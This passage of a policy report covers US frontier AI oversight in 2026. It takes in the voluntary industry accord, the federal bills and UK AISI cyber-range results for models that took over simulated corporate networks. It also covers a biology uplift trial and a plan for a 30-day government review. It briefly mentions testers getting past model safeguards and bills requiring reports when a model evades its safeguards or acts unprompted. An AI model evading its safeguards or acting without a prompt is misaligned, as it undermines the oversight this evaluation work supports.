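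Despite the ban on using section 3 as authority for licensing, opponents of review fear that the government benchmark would provide the foundation a mandatory system needs. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed the benchmark for that reason.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September gives opponents of government review an alternative in which developers check themselves. Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will:

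- run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same checks;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that repairs happen.

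The accord covers some risks that a test just before release would miss. Because the controls apply during training, they should help with agents that misbehave inside a laboratory. The companies also moved fairly fast, and by early December they had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year.

The accord's weakness is that the companies will meet regularly to write the standards for their own audits. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A listed company also hires its own financial auditor, but it can't write the accounting rules, and it faces penalties for false accounts. None of the accord's four commitments requires an AI company to publish its audits or hold back a model that fails one.

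Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. But the accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, already want legislation.

### What the bills would require

The broadest federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released on 4 June. LawAI (2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, and that Trahan joined after the announcement of Mythos. The draft would also have given the Commerce Department's testing centre a legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan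 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft to avoid sending one bill through as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

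| Proposal | Who must act | What and when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | Report serious safety incidents; undergo audits twice a year | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above set levels of computing power, revenue and spending | Publish a risk plan within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of qualifying if that is later; undergo a compliance audit every year | Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
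| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident | The duty falls on an agency, not on a company |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more | Report security incidents within 72 hours and serious model faults within seven days; certify their information every 90 days | False statements to the government are already a crime |

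DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026) describes the penalties in the June draft, IAPP describes the audit schedule, and BillTrack50 describes the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer could largely work out its own status. It counts as a large developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also face assessments by licensed private verifiers. Commerce would have to consult the public on its rules. This approach meets De Mooy's demand for predictability much better than a classified benchmark does.

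The thresholds have gaps. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt from the duties of a large developer, however capable its model. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could miss dangerous models if better methods let people build them with less computing power.

The bill also defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Someone would have to put a value on both, and a developer convinced that its model will transform medicine could justify a lot of risk.

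The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on published plans and audits rather than licensing. Developers would explain how they decide whether to release a model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verifiers, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would not settle the dispute over military access, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which would include a lawful airstrike planned with a frontier model.

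Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand address military use more directly in their October bill. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Contractors would have to disclose who can access their model weights, any thefts or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have seven days to report a problem after discovering that it was material, so a slow internal investigation could postpone the report. A developer without a large Pentagon contract would have no obligations under this bill, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

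### Where Congress stood in December

None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, dropping the broader limit that was much of what Obernolte wanted from the deal.

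The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 has better prospects, because Congress passes one almost every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The main AI dispute over the final text is about chip exports, not model review. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, and House leaders of both parties support adding some chip restrictions. Lawmakers were still circulating revised language in late November.

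Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and some outside groups want them to go further. The business group Leadership Now Project, for example, proposes letting the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But Trump can veto what Congress passes. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 senators from outside their party to override him.

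## What capability tests have found

The case for reviewing models before release starts from the claim that some frontier models give criminals and other outsiders capabilities that only states used to have. Hacking a company doesn't meet that standard, because criminal gangs were breaking into company networks long before language models existed. The best intelligence services stood apart because they could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, stay inside a network unnoticed for months, and sometimes break encryption. Tests have shown a good deal about how well models find flaws and take over networks, but much less about whether they can stay hidden. In biology, a large experiment found that models helped beginners little, though the models it used are now old.

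### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers choose a threat, such as a criminal who wants to take over a company's network, and build tasks that the attacker would have to complete. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps across several machines. Long chains are hard even for a model that rarely fails at any single step. A model with a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish the whole chain only 19 percent of the time.

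A chatbot can only describe a step, so testers connect the model to software that runs its commands and returns the results. They also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task for its trend estimates, to keep them comparable over time. On AISI's cyber ranges, testers allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still rising at that limit. A failed test may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

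Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do for someone who gets past them or steals the weights. Results from these tests are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Safeguards are improving, but they are not reliable. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's technology ministry, said that UK AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. They still found some way past the protections of every system they tested.

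A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each run. An attacker may need only one success, and a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. But on a real network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and cause the next one to fail.

Testers judge a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to estimate a model's "time horizon," the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months,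 which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the tasks were no longer hard enough to show by how much. The set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Somebody has to set a threshold, the level of capability that calls for action. This is best done before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to set the threshold just above the model's score. The American threshold for covered frontier models is secret, while OpenAI publishes its own in words.

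### The Last Ones and the problem of ten attempts

UK AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

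A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are too few to show it. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates from a small number of runs. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are:

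(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10 it is about 31 to 83 percent. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is worth comparing the two results directly. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 percent of the time. These runs alone therefore don't show that the later version was better.

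| Range | Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

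The later Mythos may well have been better. Its success on Cooling Tower suggests so, and counting only full completions can hide partial progress, because a run that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. If the improvement was real, it came without a new model name, which is a problem for a review system that has no rule on updates.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

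### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for office work, administration and research, and software that automatically looks for attacks on each machine. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

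The designers did not build a route to the goal into the range. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays an account in which the NCSC's reviewers looked for a complete route and found none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

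Two models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation by the time UK AISI published its results on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault.

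This time the difference between models is too large to be due to chance. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, its interval would run from 0 to 43 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's begins at 74 percent.

The testers gave the models a goal and no hints. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even a small criminal gang could afford these computing costs.

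Defences missing from the test might stop a model on a real network. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human team was watching the network or responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A set-up error also let both models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result therefore mostly shows what a model can do after somebody has got it inside the network.

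The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Evasion matters because much of the danger from a good intelligence service comes from its ability to stay hidden. But many organisations have no security team on duty at night, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run takes about 15.5 hours, so one that started at 6pm on a Friday would finish by 9:30 the next morning.

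The test was probably harder in some ways than attacking a real company. Most companies have old machines and forgotten accounts, and Zero Energy had neither. Haigh noted that Zero Energy's network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. A human directing the model might do better, but UK AISI did not measure that.

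### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its own product. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber security under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
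- Given only a general goal, it can devise new strategies for an attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI based its assessment on public and private automated benchmarks and on expert judgement. This leaves room for discretion, since someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Developers also have mixed motives, because calling a model dangerous advertises its capability but invites regulation and makes the model harder to sell widely.

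Outside evidence now gives the designation more weight. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that UK AISI considers the two Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy to support OpenAI's assessment. The test resembles the condition about whole attacks quite closely, except that it had no security team.

There is less public evidence on the condition about unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in the then-latest release of a widely used open-source database system and built a working attack on it. Irregular also used the model to find other flaws, which it is reporting to the organisations concerned. This is impressive, and it involved real software rather than a simulation, but it falls some way short of finding flaws in many critical systems.

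### Flaws in real software

The early partners of Mythos have produced the most useful evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic gave them the model through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World collected the results of the first month:

- Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model.
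- Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.
- About 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, between them had more than 10,000 reports of high or critical flaws.

Mozilla's figure of 271 flaws is the most convincing because its engineers changed the browser to fix them, which they are unlikely to have done without good reason. The total of 10,000 counts everything the model flagged, so it may include duplicates and mistakes. The danger also depends on how many of the flaws an attacker could reach, which the total does not measure.

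These defenders were working on their own products, with the source code and colleagues who could explain it. An outsider attacking a company's private software would often have neither. However, anyone can read open-source code. The Decoder reports that a separate test by the security firm XBOW confirmed the model's strength at analysing source code, so attackers could probably use this ability on open-source software too.

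Finding thousands of flaws used to take a large team of rare specialists, and a few governments were among those who could afford one. For this kind of work, the claim that models give outsiders a state's capabilities looks largely right, if outsiders can get a model this good without its safeguards.

### The December statement on cryptography

Breaking encryption is an even clearer example of something only states used to do. On 2 December, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a statement on AI companies' cryptographic discoveries. According to The Paypers, they did not name the affected systems, but they expect cybercriminals and America's adversaries to gain capabilities of this kind.

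They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that on the same day the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. Both judgements can be right. A foreign service can store an encrypted file now and wait for a way to read it, so a military secret that must be kept until 2050 may be at risk even if online banking is safe this year. The NSA was writing to the owners of military and intelligence systems, who have many such secrets.

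One public disclosure came on 30 November, when Anthropic described a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts consider the attack far from breaking either standard as used today.

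The rest is hard to weigh without knowing which cryptography is involved. The companies had reason to be careful, and the government agencies examined their findings, so this is better evidence than a developer's claim alone. But outside cryptographers have not seen the discoveries, so they cannot check them.

Cryptography also shows a limit of reviewing models before release. Once a model has helped someone find a new way to break a code, other people can use the method without the model. Someone who steals the method from the developer's files can use it even if the model is never released.

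### The biology trial

For biological weapons, the question is whether a model helps a person do practical laboratory work. Models do very well on written tests, and according to DSIT's release on UK AISI's work, they outscored researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. But a beginner in a laboratory also has to choose the right materials, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

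*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

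The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five with the internet alone (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the experiment could not show much about this outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or raised them more than two and a half times.

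Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

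Models often gave people wrong genetic sequences or told them to order the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot the mistakes. Both the group with models and the group without them rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people using models came to think less of them, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

This trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn any beginner into a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots in 2026, because it ended in August 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Models that make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials would remove one of the obstacles participants faced. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist might gain more from help with one difficult step, or might not need help.

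Evidence from after the trial is more limited. DSIT said in its release that AI systems have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. That suggests more help from AI than Hong and colleagues' main result did, but it is compatible with their finding on intermediate steps. According to R&D World, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns when it announced the model in April 2026. The restriction shows OpenAI's concern but not how much the model would help someone in a laboratory, which only a repeat of the trial with current models would measure well.

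### What attackers have done so far

Attacks using AI have increased, but most seem simple. If models already gave criminals a state's capabilities, there should be some sign of it in real attacks. The attackers use free tools such as ARTEX, which run several AI agents together to look for weaknesses. Security professionals built such tools to test their own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count by the firm Infrawatch of 8,105 machines running them, though some of those presumably belong to legitimate testers.

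The NCSC has recorded several incidents involving such tools since September, and in some of them attackers got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were finding weak passwords and badly configured services within minutes, rather than using new flaws or old ones that the victims had failed to patch.

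Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not new methods of attack. His agency thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered ransomware against critical infrastructure by 2028. It names China, already a capable attacker, as the state best placed to use AI against Britain.

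The attacks on record mostly involve criminals doing what they already did, but faster and more cheaply. These attacks are a serious problem for a hospital with weak passwords, but they fall short of what a state can do. They don't show that the tests are wrong, because OpenAI restricts what the public can do with Astra and some of the most skilful attacks may still be undiscovered. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and events after that will be a better check on the tests.

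### Whether defenders gain more

Sceptics accept that models are good at finding software flaws but point out that defenders can use the models too. Their best example is Mozilla's repairs. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, it can protect everyone who installs the update, while an attacker who finds the same flaw still has to break into each victim's computer. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American defences by finding flaws, responding to attacks and repairing systems at machine speed, but that this will not happen automatically.

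Leaders of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are less sure about the timing. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they expect AI to improve defence "over time" but to change both attack and defence within months.

Defenders may well be slower to use agents. An attacker need not care if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a bank that lets an agent change the bank's systems must be sure it won't stop payments. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He thinks the obstacles are mostly organisational, and that defenders should automate the lowest-risk tasks first, such as advising a human.

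Much also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its maker uses a model to find and fix 80 of them. If the model tends to find the same flaws each time, an attacker who runs it later will find almost none of the remaining 20. But if each search independently has an 80 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker will find about 16 of them. Real software is probably somewhere in between, and a developer could measure the overlap by running the same model on the same code many times.

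Further tests would help settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from frontier models. UK AISI could run Zero Energy again with a human security team on duty, first without a frontier model to help the team and then with one. If Astra still succeeded nearly every time against a team that was also using Astra, the sceptics' case would be weaker. Separate trials like the one in biology could measure how much a model helps human attackers and defenders of different skill levels.

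Outside the laboratory, the most useful measure is how often organisations install fixes before attacks begin. For each serious flaw, somebody would record when a researcher found it, when half of the affected organisations had installed the fix, and when the first attack came. Defenders would be gaining if the fix reached most organisations before the first attack more often than in 2025. An average could mislead, though, since big banks might become much safer while small hospitals fell further behind.

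Incident counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives figures that could be a baseline for Britain. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, had to help with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. That year ended just before the recent attacks with automated tools, so next year's figures will be a useful comparison. But a rise could also come from better reporting or from a conflict with Russia or Iran, and a fall could mean that attackers got better at hiding.

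## Whether the government can test models well enough in thirty days

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models later took over. American officials get at most 30 days with a covered frontier model before it goes to the developer's trusted partners. That is probably enough time to notice a big jump in hacking ability, if the tests are ready before the model arrives. It is not enough time to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or to repeat the tests when a developer changes the model near the end. Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews go, because the White House has not published its framework for them.

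### What is known about the August framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework. Much of what has come out since then rests on people who spoke anonymously:

- A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- On 4 August, officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it. People familiar with the meeting described this in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.
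- Three people said the reviews would focus on the best American models and exempt open-weight ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported.

Accounts differ on who saw the text before the meeting. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports, citing Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details on the day of the meeting. Both could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final version. Nvidia staff also took part in the August talks, according to ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,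 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

It is unclear who runs the reviews from day to day, but there is better evidence about particular models because OpenAI has spoken on the record. On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes a stricter arrangement in which the administration approved each customer's access. Twelve days after the launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release.

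GPT-6 Astra came after the framework. In August OpenAI said it would ask government agencies to test the model's cyber capabilities before release and would give outside testers guidance and security measures, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed that the voluntary review had taken place and called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. It is not publicly known what the testers found, how long they had, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

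OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's own choice. GPT-5.6 is therefore the clearest case of officials changing a release date by asking for a delay, and that happened before the framework existed.

Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration's AI task force met the big developers on 3 December, but the dates it announced were for their separate voluntary accord. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and CNA reports that they will aim for a first review by board committees by then.

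### Who would do the testing

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and no computers. Most of the cost of testing is paying people to build realistic tests and work out what the results mean. Computing costs less. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $429, so a dozen would cost about $5,000.

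Keeping such a team together is hard without steady leadership. The successor to April's short-lived director resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that expects the government to test its models has good reason to want quick, competent testers.

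Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre now answers informally to a White House office. If so, political pressure could distort its findings. Staff might soften a finding that a new model is good at attacking water systems if the president were due to praise its developer a week later, and without published reports, nobody outside would notice.

Closer ties to the White House could also make the centre more effective. A warning may change nothing if it stays in a small Commerce office, but a senior White House official can ring the developer's chief executive the same day. The centre could have this influence and keep its independence if its testers signed and dated their report before anyone at the White House read it, and published a version later. The informal reporting line is more worrying because publication has halted.

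CAISSI and the NSA have different strengths. CAISSI's first voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The NSA can build tests from classified knowledge of real attacks. A sensible division would leave classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA and give CAISSI everything else, including biology and checks after release.

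The June order doesn't set out such a division, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. Two agencies could ask a developer for the same test, or each could assume that the other had done it. Unlike CAISI, the NSA also uses the models it reviews.

Private testers can do some of the work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. They also depend on the developers, which can limit their access or stop using them.

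On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. Its leaders are Jay Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

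Trump did not assign the force any testing, but it could decide who runs the tests, and Kupor could help with hiring. Michael's role in the dispute with Anthropic could make other developers doubt that their safety reviews are separate from their contract talks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration is framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this framing overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

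### A plan for one model

The government receives Heron, the invented model from the earlier timeline, on Monday 1 March 2027. The thirty days from then include only 22 working days. Suppose the reviewers already have two simulated networks, plan twelve attempts on each, and have six experts with the right clearances.

| Stage | Days | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | 1–3 | 3 |
| Building the test setup | 4–10 | 5 |
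| Repeated runs | 11–14 | 2, plus a weekend |
| Expert review | 15–24 | 8 |
| Developer's fix and retest | 25–28 | 2, plus a weekend |
| Final judgement | 29–30 | 2 |

The reviewers can run Heron on the developer's servers or on their own. Using the developer's servers is quicker, but the developer might see the prompts, which could reveal a classified test. A government copy keeps the tests secret, but someone has to supply enough computing power and guard the weights. Arranging that in three days is optimistic unless the reviewers prepared in February.

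Next, engineers spend a week connecting Heron to the software that runs its commands and trying a few practice attempts. The practice matters because Heron may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as a password that doesn't work in the simulated network.

The attempts themselves are quick if the reviewers can run all 24 at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so four days would be enough even for attempts twice as long. Running 24 attempts of median length one after another would take almost 43 days.

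Expert review takes longest. If an expert needs 15 hours to review the record of one attempt, 24 attempts need 360 hours, or seven and a half days for six people working eight hours a day. Scoring only the outcome would save most of that time, but it can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. Checking only the booking would miss the mistake. On a cyber range, Heron might succeed only because the engineers left an unintended way in, or fail one step from the end because a machine crashed.

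More computers would do little to shorten the two longest stages, setup and review. More experts would help, but they need clearances, so an agency would have to start looking for them before 1 March.

### An update on day 25

The experts finish on Wednesday 24 March and report that Heron can take over both networks. The next morning the developer delivers a new version.

How much testing the reviewers have to repeat depends on what the developer changed. If it only added a filter that blocks dangerous requests, most of the earlier results still apply, because the reviewers tested Heron with its safeguards off. They can spend the remaining days trying to get past the filter.

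If the developer retrained the model, the earlier results describe a version that nobody will release. The reviewers can repeat the 24 attempts by Sunday night, but that leaves two working days, or 96 expert hours. In that time they could study about six attempts properly, but they would have no time left to write up their findings.

A quicker check is to give both versions the same 200 short tasks. If each version solves about half of them, a gap of roughly ten percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance. The test could miss a smaller improvement, or one that appears only in long attacks.

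Reviewers could avoid some of this by asking for the version the developer intends to release and recording a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A late change to the weights would then extend the review. The bill that Gottheimer introduced in November with Representative Mike Lawler would partly address the problem. It provides for 30 days of testing, with a possible 30 more, and for another review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model, though officials would still have to decide which changes are substantial. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which seems a fair way to stop reviews from dragging on.

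### What the tests can miss

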